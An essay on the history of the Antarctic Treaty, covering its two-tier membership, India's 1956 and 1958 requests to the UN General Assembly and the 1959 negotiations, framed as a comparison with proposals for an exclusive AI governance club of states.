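# United Nations challenges to the Antarctic Treaty group by India and Malaysia, and what they mean for an AI governance club

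## How Antarctica is governed and how the UN takes up a question

Antarctica covers about 13.9 million square kilometres, a tenth of the Earth's land, and has no native population or government. Its basic rules come from the Antarctic Treaty, which twelve states signed in Washington on 1 December 1959. Any member of the United Nations may join the treaty, but only the original twelve and later members that do substantial research on the continent take decisions. Diplomats call these states the consultative parties. The other members, called non-consultative parties, must obey the treaty but have no part in its decisions.

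India asked the UN General Assembly to discuss Antarctica in 1956 and again in 1958, before the treaty existed. In 1983 Malaysia, with Antigua and Barbuda, put the subject on the Assembly's agenda, and two decades of dispute followed over who may govern a region that matters to everyone. A similar dispute now surrounds proposals for an AI governance club. Such a club would be a small group of states, chosen for their AI capability or shared values, that would set rules for advanced AI affecting others.

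### The seven claims

In the first half of the twentieth century, seven states made formal claims to parts of Antarctica, most of them wedges that narrow towards the South Pole. The longitudes here come from the UN Secretary-General's 1984 study *Question of Antarctica*.

| Claimant state | Sector | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 45°–136° E and 142°–160° E | The largest claim, about two fifths of the continent |
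| France | 136°–142° E | Adélie Land, between the two Australian sectors |
| New Zealand | 160° E–150° W | The Ross Dependency |
| Norway | 20° W–45° E | Queen Maud Land; no defined northern or southern limit as of 1984 |
| United Kingdom | 20°–80° W | Contains the whole Argentine sector |
| Argentina | 25°–74° W | |
| Chile | 53°–90° W | |

Nobody claimed the remaining 15 per cent or so, between Chile's western limit and New Zealand's eastern one. The claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile conflicted on the eastern side of Chile's sector, between 53° and 74° W. This strip includes much of the Antarctic Peninsula, the part of the continent closest to South America. Britain relied on discovery and a long display of authority, while Argentina and Chile relied more on proximity and on the geological continuity of their own land with the Antarctic.

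The overlapping claims led to clashes. In 1943 the crew of a British warship removed bronze plaques that an Argentine expedition had put up the year before. In 1952 an Argentine party at Hope Bay opened fire to make a British scientific expedition withdraw, and a year later British policemen dismantled Argentine and Chilean huts on Deception Island and arrested two Argentines. From 1949, however, the three governments assured each other every year that they saw no need to send warships south of 60° S, apart from routine movements. Britain took the sovereignty question to the International Court of Justice in 1955, but Argentina and Chile would not accept the court's jurisdiction, so the case went no further.

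The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the seven claims and made none of their own, but both kept the option of doing so later. President Roosevelt's 1939 orders to the United States Antarctic Service forbade its members to do anything that might imply acceptance of a foreign claim, but allowed them to drop written American claims from aircraft or leave them in cairns, without announcing it. In May 1958, the American note proposing a treaty conference reserved "the right to assert a territorial claim or claims". The Soviet reply reserved the same right, basing it on the voyages of Bellingshausen and Lazarev in the early nineteenth century.

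### The Geophysical Year and the twelve signatories

Scientists found a way around the dispute over sovereignty before diplomats did. The International Geophysical Year of 1957–58 was a worldwide research programme, with Antarctica among its priority areas. Its Antarctic planning conference, held in Paris in 1955, stalled over sovereignty until its president won support for a statement that the conference's objectives were exclusively scientific. Twelve states then did research in Antarctica under the programme: the seven claimant states, the United States, the Soviet Union, Belgium, Japan and South Africa.

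These states also negotiated the treaty. The United States invited the other eleven in May 1958, and the conference met in Washington from 15 October to 1 December 1959. The United Nations study includes the defence that any interested state could have joined the Geophysical Year, so choosing the invitees this way excluded nobody who wanted to do Antarctic research at the time. That seems correct, but it is a weaker defence than it sounds, because some states were not yet independent when the Geophysical Year began. Malaya, now part of Malaysia, became independent two months later, on 31 August 1957, and Antigua and Barbuda remained under British rule until 1981.

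### What the treaty provides

Article I of *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961) reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes. It bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, but lets states use soldiers and military equipment to support research. Article V bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. The treaty covers everything south of 60° S.

Article IV leaves the question of sovereignty open. A state that joins the treaty does not give up any claim it has made, which satisfied the seven claimant states, or any "basis of claim", which satisfied the United States and the Soviet Union. Nor does it commit itself to recognising any other state's claim. Under the article's second paragraph, nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can support or undermine a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. States therefore gain no legal advantage by building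 huts or pulling down a rival's.

Under Article XII, all the consultative parties must agree to an amendment and ratify it. Non-consultative parties then have two years to ratify it too. A party that does not ceases to be a member of the treaty.

The treaty has no expiry date, but Article XII provides for a review. From 23 June 1991, thirty years after the treaty entered into force, any consultative party could call for a conference of all members. Non-consultative parties, which otherwise had no vote, could vote there. The conference could approve an amendment by a majority that included most of the consultative parties. The amendment would take effect only after every consultative party had ratified it, so any one of them could block it. If an amendment had not taken effect within two years, any member could give notice of withdrawal and leave two years after giving notice.

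### From accession to a vote

Read together, Articles IX and XIII create a two-tier membership, in which only some members make decisions. The example of Norland, an imaginary UN member, illustrates this.

Article XIII opens the treaty to any UN member. To join, Norland only needs to deposit an instrument of accession with the United States government, which keeps the treaty's records, and no existing member can refuse it. A state outside the UN would need an invitation, and every consultative party would have to consent. Once it joins, Norland must keep its activities in Antarctica peaceful and give advance notice of its expeditions, and its scientists may work anywhere on the continent.

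Norland still has no say in the rules. Under Article IX(1), representatives meet regularly to draw up measures on such matters as research, jurisdiction and the conservation of living resources. Under Article IX(4), a measure takes effect once every state entitled to attend those meetings has approved it, and Norland is not entitled to attend. It also cannot send inspectors to other states' stations, because Article VII gives that power only to consultative parties. Before 1983, Norland could not have attended the meetings at all. Since then, according to the handbook *The Antarctic Treaty System*, the consultative parties have invited non-consultative parties to their meetings, where they cannot block a consensus.

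To get a vote, Norland must meet the activity requirement in Article IX(2), which is to show its interest in Antarctica "by conducting substantial scientific research activity there". The article gives two examples, a scientific station or a scientific expedition. The drafters did not define how much research is "substantial", and practice has changed. Poland joined in 1961 but became a consultative party only in 1977, after doing three years of research and building a station. *Achieving Consultative Party Status* (Walton 2017) traces a change to the Dutch application of 1990, after which a state no longer needed its own station or national expedition and could count science done in cooperation with others. That made a vote easier to get, though it would still be hard for a poor country. Since 1998 an applicant must also have accepted the treaty's Environmental Protocol, a 1991 agreement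 on protecting the Antarctic environment.

Even if Norland has done all this, it is unclear whether it now has a right to a vote or is only asking for one. *The law, politics and science in the Consultative Party acknowledgement process* (Shibata, 2024) argues that Article IX(2) entitles any member that does the research to a vote, and that the existing consultative parties only acknowledge that it has done so. Britain and the United States argued about this in 1977 over Poland, with Britain speaking of "admission" and the United States of "acknowledgement". Shibata says the American view prevailed, but Walton reports nearly the opposite, that those who wanted a discretionary test won. The two accounts are probably compatible, because Shibata adds that all the consultative parties must agree to the acknowledgement. Norland may therefore have a legal right to vote, but it cannot use that right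 until every consultative party agrees that it qualifies.

*The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* (Ferrada, 2026) calls this a de facto veto. Belarus, Canada and Türkiye all applied at the consultative parties' meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026, and none succeeded. Some of the objections concerned science. Russia doubted whether Canada did enough research, given that it had no dedicated Antarctic infrastructure. Other objections were political. At the 2024 meeting, many consultative parties cited "current political circumstances" against Belarus, which had supported Russia's invasion of Ukraine, although the wording of Article IX(2) does not make foreign policy a test.

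If Norland is approved, it gains the same power to block future measures and applicants, but its seat is less secure than a founder's. Article IX(2) gives a later member its seat only "during such time as" it keeps up substantial research, whereas the original signatories are named in the preamble and would keep their votes even if they closed their last stations.

The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty's *Parties* lists 58 members, half of them consultative. There is a respectable case for letting only the consultative members make decisions. States that run stations and send people onto the ice know the place and bear the burden of the rules, and a state that wants a say can, in principle, earn one. But the existing consultative members decide whether a new state has qualified.

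### How a subject reaches the General Assembly

Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, regardless of what it spends on polar research, so the Assembly was the natural place for a state to complain about the Antarctic Treaty. Getting a subject discussed there takes several steps.

A government first asks for an item to be placed on the General Assembly's agenda, with a memorandum explaining why. The request goes to the General Committee, a 28-member steering body made up of the Assembly's president, its 21 vice-presidents and the chairs of its six main committees. Under the United Nations' *Rules of procedure*, the committee may recommend that the Assembly take up the item, reject it or leave it for a later session. It may debate the item's substance only where that bears on its recommendation. A state that requested the item but has no seat on the committee may attend and speak,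 but not vote.

The Assembly itself then decides whether to place the item on its agenda, a step called inscription, which can come to a vote. The provisional rules that the United Nations adopted in 1946 already let a simple majority of members present and voting add or delete an item. Opponents can therefore keep an item off the agenda without answering the argument for it, and a government that expects to lose the vote may prefer to withdraw its request.

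Once an item is placed on the agenda, the Assembly normally refers it to one of its main committees, on which all members sit. In the 1980s, the Question of Antarctica, a title India had used in the 1950s and that returned in 1983, went to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and security. Delegations debate the item in committee, negotiate a draft resolution and vote on it. If the committee approves the draft, the full Assembly, called the plenary, takes a final vote. Most resolutions need a simple majority, while important questions need two thirds. Abstentions do not count as votes.

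### What a resolution can do, and whom a treaty binds

A successful resolution has limited legal force. The UN Charter lets the Assembly discuss questions and make recommendations, which members are free to ignore except on the UN's internal affairs, such as its budget. On Antarctica, the Assembly could ask the Secretary-General for a study, as it did in December 1983, or urge the consultative parties to change their practices. It could not amend the treaty, give Norland a vote or stop a meeting. Such a resolution works by embarrassing the parties and recording how many governments object.

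Under a long-standing rule, which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties restated in 1969, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. (A treaty rule can come to bind outsiders if it becomes general custom, but that has to be proved separately.) As a matter of treaty law, then, a government that had never joined the Antarctic Treaty was not bound by its ban on new claims. The twelve original members anticipated this problem, and in Article X they promised to make "appropriate efforts", consistent with the UN Charter, so that "no one" would act in Antarctica against the treaty's principles. Article X requires members to press outsiders to comply, but it does not oblige outsiders to do so.

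The UN debates also cover two other ways of governing Antarctica, trusteeship and the common heritage of mankind. Trusteeship is the administration of a territory under UN supervision, which the Charter's drafters created for peoples not yet self-governing. The common heritage of mankind is the principle that an area belongs to no state and that states should manage it for the benefit of all and share the proceeds. A claimant state could not accept that principle for Antarctica and keep the claim that Article IV preserves.

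## India's 1956 request to the General Assembly

On 17 February 1956, Arthur Lall, India's permanent representative to the United Nations, asked the Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, to put "The Question of Antarctica" on the provisional agenda of the General Assembly's next session. The UN issued the request four days later as *Letters dated 17 February 1956 addressed to the Secretary-General* (1956). India had never sent an expedition to Antarctica, and the request surprised the states that had. On 14 November, V. K. Krishna Menon, who led India's delegation, withdrew the item before the Assembly could debate it.

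### Why India raised the subject

India's foreign secretary, Subimal Dutt, set out the official reasons in a secret telegram to Indian missions on 1 March 1956 (*Telegram, from Foreign Secretary to Indian Embassies*, Wilson Center Digital Archive). Dutt wrote that nobody lived in Antarctica but states might still fight over it, which would be disastrous in the atomic age. He warned that the rival claims could lead to major conflicts if governments did not act, and that even test explosions there might damage the climate of the whole world. He also hoped for useful work on weather and cosmic rays.

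Indian officials worried especially about the monsoon, the summer rains on which most of the country's farming depended. The monsoon winds pick up much of their moisture over the southern Indian Ocean, so it was not absurd to ask whether a disturbance farther south might affect them. British officials dismissed the idea, and they had the stronger case on the direct effects of heat. A ten-megaton bomb releases enough energy to melt about 0.14 cubic kilometres of ice, and Antarctica holds roughly 27 million cubic kilometres. Fallout was a sounder reason for concern. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific had contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and a month later India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called for a halt to testing.

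No government had announced plans to test weapons in Antarctica. The US State Department, under some pressure from Australia, considered giving India an assurance on this point but never raised it with the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme. An assurance would have met part of India's main stated concern while giving up little, though it would not have bound the Soviet Union.

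A second worry was the International Geophysical Year. In a secret paper of 3 March, the Indian foreign ministry's historians suspected that the expeditions then heading south were "ostensibly" scientific and were achieving at least as much operationally as in geophysics. Their example was the Soviet flag raised on 13 February over a base in the Australian sector, four days before Lall's letter. The paper, which the Wilson Center Digital Archive holds as *Excerpt from Papers Prepared by the Historical Division on Antarctica* (1956), also lists whaling worth nearly £25 million a year, hopes of mineral wealth, and possible uses for nuclear tests and for air and submarine bases.

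The paper overstates its case by citing thirty countries active in connection with the Geophysical Year, when only twelve worked in Antarctica itself. It also dates from two weeks after the request, so it may record reasons that officials assembled afterwards rather than their original ones. Even so, the suspicion was reasonable. American policy papers of the following year treated scientific activity as a basis for territorial claims, and American planners expected the Soviet stations to outlast the Geophysical Year.

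India also had broader political aims. In April 1955, 29 Asian and African governments had met at Bandung in Indonesia, where they condemned colonialism and called for a suspension of nuclear tests. Nehru was trying to build a group of states that sided with neither Washington nor Moscow, and Antarctica involved several of that group's concerns. Britain and France had claims there, the superpowers were building stations, and most countries had no part in what happened there.

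Yet anti-colonialism only partly explains the request, because India did not attack the territorial claims. Dutt instructed the missions to say that India did not wish to censure anyone or take sides, and that its move was in no way against the interests of the governments concerned. This may have been tact, but Nehru may also have cared more about disarmament than about who owned Antarctica.

Menon's part in the request is harder to establish. Some Indian diplomats suspected the idea was his. McGarr (2011), in *"India's Rasputin"?*, describes Menon as one of Nehru's closest political confidants, but also writes of British and American "misperceptions" about how India made its foreign policy. Western accounts from the time therefore call for some caution about Menon's influence. The documents of March 1956 show the foreign ministry itself developing and defending the case.

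### From trusteeship to "peaceful utilisation"

Lall's request named the subject but left India's aim unclear. India had not yet written the explanatory memorandum, and newspapers reported that it wanted to place the continent under UN trusteeship. Chile reacted to those reports. Indian officials in Buenos Aires sent Delhi a summary of the Chilean press, now in the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *Message from Buenos Aires to Ministry of External Affairs, External Publicity Division* (1956). According to *La Nación*, a Santiago newspaper, Chile's foreign minister had already rejected the proposal and had told Chile's representatives in New York and New Delhi to do the same.

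*El Mercurio*, another Santiago newspaper, argued on legal grounds that the Assembly had no right to discuss Chile's Antarctic sector. Chile regarded the sector as its own territory, and Article 2(7) of the UN Charter keeps the organisation out of matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The editorial writer also asked what Indians would have thought if Chile had proposed UN trusteeship for Pondicherry, which India had recently recovered from France, and Goa, which it was demanding from Portugal.

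The comparison was clever, but the jurisdiction argument was circular, because a state cannot make a disputed territory a domestic matter just by declaring its title unquestionable. *El Mercurio* was also too confident in denying any serious danger of conflict in Antarctica, given the shooting at Hope Bay only four years earlier.

By 1 March Dutt was trying to calm the reaction. Dutt wrote in a telegram that India was "only placing item on provisional agenda" for the present and would consult the interested governments before going further. India wanted a general debate that would allow "clarification". The telegram does not mention trusteeship. Dutt asked for a separate explanation to be given in New Zealand, whose government was greatly concerned.

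India narrowed the request again in the autumn. In *Letters dated 12 September 1956 addressed to the Secretary-General* (1956), Lall amended the February request, and the item became "The Peaceful Utilization of Antarctica". In its explanatory memorandum of 16 October, India asked all nations to agree to use the continent only for peaceful purposes and not to extend Cold War tensions to it. India now wanted a declaration from the Assembly, and proposed no UN administration and no change to the territorial claims.

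In Foreign Office minutes, British officials objected to the original idea of trusteeship because the system existed to protect a territory's inhabitants, and Antarctica had none. This was a fair description of the system's main purpose, but it did not legally rule out a trusteeship for Antarctica. The US State Department studied the question in 1957, in papers that Boggs (1957) circulated with *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat*, and found nothing in the UN Charter that excluded uninhabited areas. Article 76 lists furthering international peace and security as the first aim of trusteeship, which was close to India's own reason for raising the subject.

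The procedure was a much greater obstacle. Under Article 77, the states responsible for administering a territory can voluntarily place it under trusteeship. Article 79 requires the "states directly concerned" to agree on the terms and the Assembly to approve them. The State Department read this as requiring a two-thirds majority in the Assembly. (If the states designate the area as strategic, the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, must approve the terms instead.) The Assembly could therefore recommend a trusteeship for Antarctica but could not impose one on the claimant states.

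The United States had proposed internationalising Antarctica eight years before India did. In 1948 it suggested a trusteeship to Britain, Argentina and Chile, under which the claimants and the United States would pool their claims and administer the continent together. When that met opposition, it offered all seven claimant states a condominium, a form of joint rule outside the trusteeship system. Only Britain and New Zealand accepted this even as a basis for discussion. Australia, Argentina and Chile refused on grounds of sovereignty, Norway thought it unnecessary, and France wanted a scheme that left each state's sovereignty intact. By 1956 the claimants had therefore already turned down internationalisation from a friendly power that offered them a share in running the continent, and they were unlikely to welcome it from India.

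### Rival claimants on the same side

Argentina's reaction shows why even a mild debate seemed dangerous. On 7 March the Indian embassy in Buenos Aires reported on a talk with Castiñeiras, the under-secretary handling the matter (*Telegram from Indian Embassy in Argentina on Antarctica Issue*, 1956, Wilson Center Digital Archive). Castiñeiras said that international discussions of this kind always drew in the Falkland Islands, which Argentina also claims. India promised to show the Argentines its memorandum in advance, but he remained uneasy. He said that debates often led to decisions and that Argentina could accept no interference with its sovereignty.

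The Indian diplomats thought Argentina's domestic politics mattered too. The military had overthrown President Juan Perón the previous September. Perón had stirred up nationalist feeling over the Falklands and Antarctica, so the new government could not look weaker than he had on either. It also needed economic help from wealthier countries, including Britain, and did not want to draw attention to its disputes with them. Castiñeiras said that relations with Britain were now good and that the two governments would eventually settle their differences. The embassy concluded that Argentina would prefer to leave the matter alone.

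Britain had similar reasons to avoid a debate. Its court cases against Argentina and Chile had lapsed on 16 March 1956, a month after Lall's letter, and a UN discussion could expose all three countries' claims to scrutiny by governments that recognised none of them. *Defending polar empire* (Howkins, 2008) describes the result as an uneasy alliance between Latin America and the British Commonwealth, which both wanted to keep Antarctica off the UN's agenda.

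Britain first tried to persuade India through the Commonwealth, to which India belonged. British officials prepared a brief for the June meeting of Commonwealth prime ministers, and the Commonwealth governments with Antarctic interests asked India to withdraw the item. After India declined, Britain let Argentina and Chile lead the opposition at the UN. This was sensible, because a British campaign against an Indian proposal would have looked like an empire defending its property and could not have won the Latin American votes.

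Chile did much of the lobbying against India's item. Óscar Pinochet de la Barra, a second secretary at the Chilean mission, briefed the Latin American group on the "South American Antarctic", which lay within the security zone of the Rio Treaty, the 1947 defence pact of the American states. The group decided to oppose the item firmly. Its chairman, the Ecuadorian ambassador, met Lall several times, and Chile's ambassador in New York discussed the matter at length with Hammarskjöld. Miguel Serrano, Chile's ambassador in New Delhi, lobbied Nehru directly.

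### Counting the votes

The UN had 79 members on 14 November, so India needed 40 votes to put its item on the agenda if every delegation voted. The Assembly never voted on the request, but a rough count can indicate each side's likely support.

| Group | Members | Expected position |
|---|---|---|
| Asian and African states, except Israel, South Africa and Nationalist China | 26 | Mostly for |
| Soviet bloc | 9 | For |
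| Yugoslavia | 1 | Probably for |
| Latin America | 20 | Against |
| Australia, Britain, France, New Zealand and Norway | 5 | Against |
| United States | 1 | Undecided until November, then against |
| Others, mostly in Western Europe | 17 | Uncertain, many of them American allies |

On the most generous assumptions, India had 36 votes. Thirteen of these belonged to states that had joined the UN since December 1955, so the request would have been much less likely to succeed a year earlier. Opponents of the request had 26 votes. India could have won if most of the 17 uncertain states had abstained.

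But India could not rely on all 36. Turkey, Iraq, Iran, Pakistan, Thailand and the Philippines belonged to military alliances that included Britain. If those six had voted against, India would have trailed 30 votes to 32, not counting the uncertain states.

The United States therefore mattered more for its influence on other governments than for its own vote. It stayed undecided for most of 1956. It had no claim to defend and had once favoured internationalisation itself, and some State Department officials saw advantages in a UN debate. But the Latin American governments pressed the United States to oppose the item, and on 5 November it decided to do so.

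That was an unusual time for the United States to help Britain at the UN. British and French paratroops landed in Egypt the same day, 5 November, in an invasion that Washington publicly opposed. Soviet troops had attacked Budapest the day before to crush the Hungarian uprising. The two crises probably also hurt India's chances in other ways. They occupied the Assembly in emergency sessions, which Chile chaired. India condemned the attack on Egypt but abstained on one resolution against the Soviet intervention in Hungary and opposed another, which damaged its reputation for impartiality. Some delegations already suspected it of acting for Moscow over Antarctica.

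The regular session opened on 12 November. Two days later Menon withdrew the item, saying that India did not want to add to international controversy. According to the State Department papers that Boggs circulated, however, India withdrew when it saw that there might be no majority for putting the item on the agenda. Dutt (1959), in *Telegram from Foreign Secretary Subimal Dutt to the India Embassy*, wrote that India had not pressed for a debate because of opposition, "particularly from Latin American countries". (The archive dates this telegram to July 1959, though its contents fit July 1958 better.) Suez and Hungary may have determined when India withdrew, but it was short of votes before either crisis began.

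The opponents could probably have defeated a resolution even if India had got the item onto the agenda. Recommendations on peace and security need two thirds of the votes, so with all 79 members voting, 27 could block one. The opposition already had 26. It still fought hard to keep the item off the agenda, which suggests that Castiñeiras spoke for other states besides Argentina and that the claimant states feared the debate itself.

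### Whether the opposition mattered more than the proposal

Howkins argues that the opposition to India's request mattered more to Antarctic history than the request itself. Britain, Argentina and Chile were in a bitter dispute over the Antarctic Peninsula, but they worked together against the request without settling that dispute. Howkins thinks this set an important precedent for the 1959 treaty. Howkins also argues that Latin American opposition helped to break up any potential anti-imperial coalition over Antarctica.

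If the twenty Latin American states had sided with India, it could have counted on as many as 56 votes, enough for a two-thirds majority. Shared resentment of European empires did not win them over, because Chile and Argentina saw Britain as the imperial power in Antarctica and themselves as the rightful owners. They wanted to replace British rule there with their own, so they would have lost as much as Britain under a UN regime.

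The claim that the 1956 alliance was a precedent for the treaty needs more qualification. The three governments had already cooperated by exchanging yearly assurances about warships since 1949. Keeping an item off an agenda is also much easier than agreeing on rules for a continent. The alliance gave its members practice in setting the sovereignty dispute aside, but none in sharing decisions with the Soviet Union, which the treaty would require.

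American records also suggest that the episode did not immediately turn Washington towards a treaty. The draft policy that Boggs sent to the National Security Council's planners in May 1957 assumed that the United States would make a territorial claim, with 1 January 1959 as the target date. Its first objective was a territorial settlement that kept control with the United States and friendly powers and excluded their probable enemies. Foreign Relations of the United States' *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records that the Council adopted a policy along these lines in June. The United States would wait until the Geophysical Year was no longer a major factor and then, after a further review, announce its full claim.

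At a meeting between diplomats and military chiefs on 10 January 1958, Ambassador Paul Daniels, who handled Antarctica for the State Department, described a different approach, a possible international regime that would include the Soviet Union (*Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting*, 1958, in *Foreign Relations of the United States*). American officials had held secret talks the previous October with Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Daniels did not list Argentina or Chile among the participants, although they had led the campaign of 1956. It was still American policy to claim the unclaimed part of the continent.

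Howkins may also give the proposal too little weight. The State Department's 1957 papers mention India several times. One argument for a condominium is that the eight governments could act before Antarctica became a subject of continuing discussion at the UN. Another is that a promise to keep the peace there would reduce concern about military use. The case for trusteeship explicitly names India's concern. American officials expected India to try again and wanted an arrangement that would leave it with less to complain about. India's request gave the states active in Antarctica a reason to agree on something, though none of this shows that India caused the treaty.

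The view that India offered a model for later internationalisation is harder to defend. The trusteeship plan that alarmed Chile had an American precedent, and none of India's explanations from March onwards went as far as trusteeship. By October India was proposing neither an institution to run Antarctica nor a role for the UN after the debate. Later advocates of UN control could cite India for the principle that Antarctica concerned every state, but they had to find a plan elsewhere. India's memorandum and the treaty are most alike in the limits they place on what states may do in Antarctica. The memorandum sought to reserve the continent for peaceful purposes, as the treaty does, and the treaty also bans the nuclear explosions that India feared. This resemblance suggests that India may have influenced the treaty, though the Antarctic powers had their own reasons for not wanting bombs or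 bases near them.

A second Indian attempt in 1957 might have backfired, because the May draft called for the United States to publish its claims immediately if UN action on Antarctica appeared imminent. The State Department expected India to return to the Assembly that year, but India waited until July 1958, when it submitted *The Question of Antarctica* (1958).

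## India's 1958 request and the treaty negotiated without it

In May 1958, before India returned to the General Assembly, the United States invited the other eleven Geophysical Year states to treaty talks outside the United Nations, hoping to preserve their scientific cooperation and keep the Cold War off the continent. It did not invite India, which learned of the American note from Britain. Dutt (1958), in *Note by Foreign Secretary Subimal Dutt on Note from the United States*, called this procedure "rather extraordinary". He reasoned that Britain must have had American consent to share the note, and that the United States had avoided sending it directly because doing so would have recognised an Indian interest in Antarctica.

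In June the Soviet government informally asked how India would feel about a Soviet proposal to invite it. In *Note by Foreign Secretary Subimal Dutt to Prime Minister Nehru*, Dutt (1958) advised that India "need not show any anxiety to participate" and could tell Moscow so. Menon, by then defence minister, wanted to go to the UN instead, and the ministry followed his wishes. India might still have accepted an invitation, but these papers contain no sign that it sought one.

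### A request that India did not press

In his letter of 15 July 1958, which the United Nations circulated with an explanatory memorandum, Lall put less weight on the danger of war and more on the weather than India had in 1956. India wrote that the Antarctic ice cap, about 14,000 feet high in the interior, created currents of cold air that affected weather all over the world, and that the sea would rise by over a hundred feet if the ice melted. The memorandum also mentioned minerals and the food resources of the coastal waters.

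India's request was modest. It wanted the Assembly to call on all states to use Antarctica solely for peaceful purposes, and not to create tensions there or bring in existing ones. No state would have to renounce its rights or claims, and India proposed no UN body to run the continent. But India also held that such action "can only be taken by the world community as a whole". The memorandum does not mention the talks in Washington, but that statement was plainly an objection to them. Dutt made the point openly in his telegram to Buenos Aires, which he probably sent the day before Lall's letter. He wrote that it was unreasonable to infer that only the countries active in Antarctica during the Geophysical Year had a direct interest in it.

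India had a good argument that it should be consulted, but a weaker one that the Assembly was the only possible forum. In 1958 few states could have put a base or a bomb in Antarctica, so a promise by those states not to do so would have removed most of the danger. Neither a treaty among them nor an Assembly resolution would have bound other states.

Nehru had already agreed to wait. Walter Nash, New Zealand's prime minister, had visited Delhi in March, and The Press' *Mr Nash in India* (1958) quotes Nehru as saying that the two thought alike on many things. Nash wanted an international authority to govern the whole continent, and American and Australian officials feared that he and Nehru would launch a joint initiative at the UN. Instead, Nash's government drafted a message on 15 June asking Nehru to delay while the twelve states tried to make progress, according to Gaston (1996) in *New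 Zealand and the Antarctic Treaty 1945 to 1961*, a thesis based on New Zealand's diplomatic files. Nehru replied on 24 June that he would ask his delegation not to press for a discussion at the coming session. New Zealand had assured India that the treaty would follow UN principles and be acceptable to countries outside the talks.

Lall submitted the request three weeks after that reply. The most likely explanation is that India wanted to keep the option of a debate in case the talks failed. Dutt's telegram fits this reading, since he admitted in it that India had "no precise plan for action at this stage". Menon may also have wanted a debate more than Nehru did.

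By August, New Zealand's officials thought a debate was inevitable, whether India or the Soviet Union brought it about, and they could hardly vote against one after everything Nash had said in favour of the UN. A declaration of the kind India wanted would have suited them in most respects, but Gaston writes that they worried the Soviet Union would treat it as sufficient and stop negotiating, which would leave the territorial claims unsettled.

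India did not press the item, and the Assembly did not debate it. The following summer Dutt (1959), in *Note by Foreign Secretary Subimal Dutt on Antarctica*, advised against submitting it again because Chile and Argentina were very sensitive about the subject and India would, he wrote, "needlessly be antagonizing them". India would also have faced the Latin American bloc that had left it short of votes in 1956.

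### Who could join and who could decide

*Preparatory meetings for the Antarctic Treaty, 1958–59* (Beck, 1985) dates the twelve governments' preparatory talks in Washington from May 1958 to October 1959. Some of the twelve also met separately. The United States, Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Chile and Argentina called themselves "the Six", while "the Eleven" included every government except the Soviet Union. According to Gaston, both groups apparently met without the knowledge of the states they excluded. The Six were still meeting on 18 September 1959, when Daniels showed them a draft statement on the conference's list of subjects, according to an Australian cable reproduced in the Department of External Affairs' *Subjects for the conference* (1959).

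The Soviet Union began by suggesting that any country that wished should be able to attend the conference. Nobody supported this. It then argued that any country should be able to join the treaty afterwards, and here the other governments disagreed among themselves. Gaston gives their early positions:

| State | Position on later members |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Any state could join |
| United States | No accession clause, only a statement that the treaty did not discriminate against outsiders |
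| Britain | No accession clause, but a protocol for outsiders that set out what the parties would do if a state defied the treaty's principles |
| Chile | No accession clause |
| Australia | Only states with a genuine interest in Antarctic research |
| Japan | Members of the UN or its specialised agencies, if two thirds of the twelve accepted them; a role in decisions would depend partly on their scientific record |

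Seven of the twelve backed the American position. Chile feared that new members would weaken the claimant states. The United States and Australia wanted to keep out communist China, which did not yet hold China's seat at the UN. New Zealand's officials worried that Soviet allies with no real interest in Antarctica would join and vote with Moscow. This last fear implies that, under the original Soviet plan, a country such as India could have joined and had a vote.

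The American negotiators found exclusion hard to defend in principle. Over lunch on 11 May 1959, the Soviet ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov, told Daniels that he did not understand why other interested countries should not take part in the treaty. Daniels replied that, put that way, he fully agreed, but that the main purpose was to get a treaty. The US Department of State's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959) records the exchange. After two more meetings that week, Daniels concluded that the two governments still disagreed only on accession and the settlement of disputes.

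The instructions for the American delegation help explain Daniels's answer. The US Department of State's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* lists the seven claimant states and the Soviet Union as essential parties, without which the United States would not sign. It rules out any accession clause likely to stop one of these eight from ratifying. Chile's and Argentina's objections to new members therefore carried great weight, while India had no similar leverage because the United States would sign without it. The paper also rules out accession by countries with "a merely political interest in Antarctica", which American officials could easily have said of India.

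New Zealand drafted the compromise. Any member of the UN or its specialised agencies could join the treaty, but only the original twelve and later members active in Antarctic research would make decisions under it. New Zealand's officials wanted the rules to bind as many states as possible, while the few states active in Antarctica kept control of them. In early October 1959 both the American and the Soviet representatives praised the draft.

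This was the origin of the activity requirement. It drew on Japan's idea of judging states by their scientific record, and it gave the Soviet Union fairly open accession without threatening the position of Chile, Argentina or France. The Americans' test for membership had in effect become a test for taking part in decisions, so states with a "merely political interest" could now join but would have no vote.

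New Zealand's brief for the conference helps explain two features of the system that later caused trouble. Its officials wanted clear criteria for new decision-makers, so that the existing ones would not have to vote on each applicant and perhaps veto it. In practice the consultative parties acquired a veto anyway. New Zealand, which drafted the activity requirement, also expected the original twelve to keep their seats however little they did in Antarctica, because it wanted a voice there without paying for future expeditions.

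In November the Soviet Union proposed dropping the specialised agencies from the clause, so that any UN member could join but every other state would need a unanimous invitation. It argued that the agencies had admitted Western allies and unfairly kept out communist states. New Zealand joined Britain in objecting that this would seem to give the twelve "monopolistic power to control admission to [an] exclusive club". On 24 November the United States accepted the Soviet wording.

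New Zealand's draft had already admitted all members of the UN, although *Antarctic Treaty* (1959), an editorial in the Christchurch newspaper The Press, describes the result as Russia's plan for admitting them. The November dispute was about states outside the UN, and since invitations had to be unanimous, the United States could still keep communist China out. The change made no difference to India, which had been a UN member since 1945.

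### India's aims and the treaty text

The treaty went further on peaceful use than the declaration India had proposed, with binding prohibitions backed by inspections. India's 1958 request cannot have caused this, because the United States had already put peaceful use into the outline it prepared in March 1958, after talks with Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Gaston found that there was little argument over the principle afterwards. India's 1956 request came early enough to have had some influence, but the twelve had their own security reasons for supporting peaceful use.

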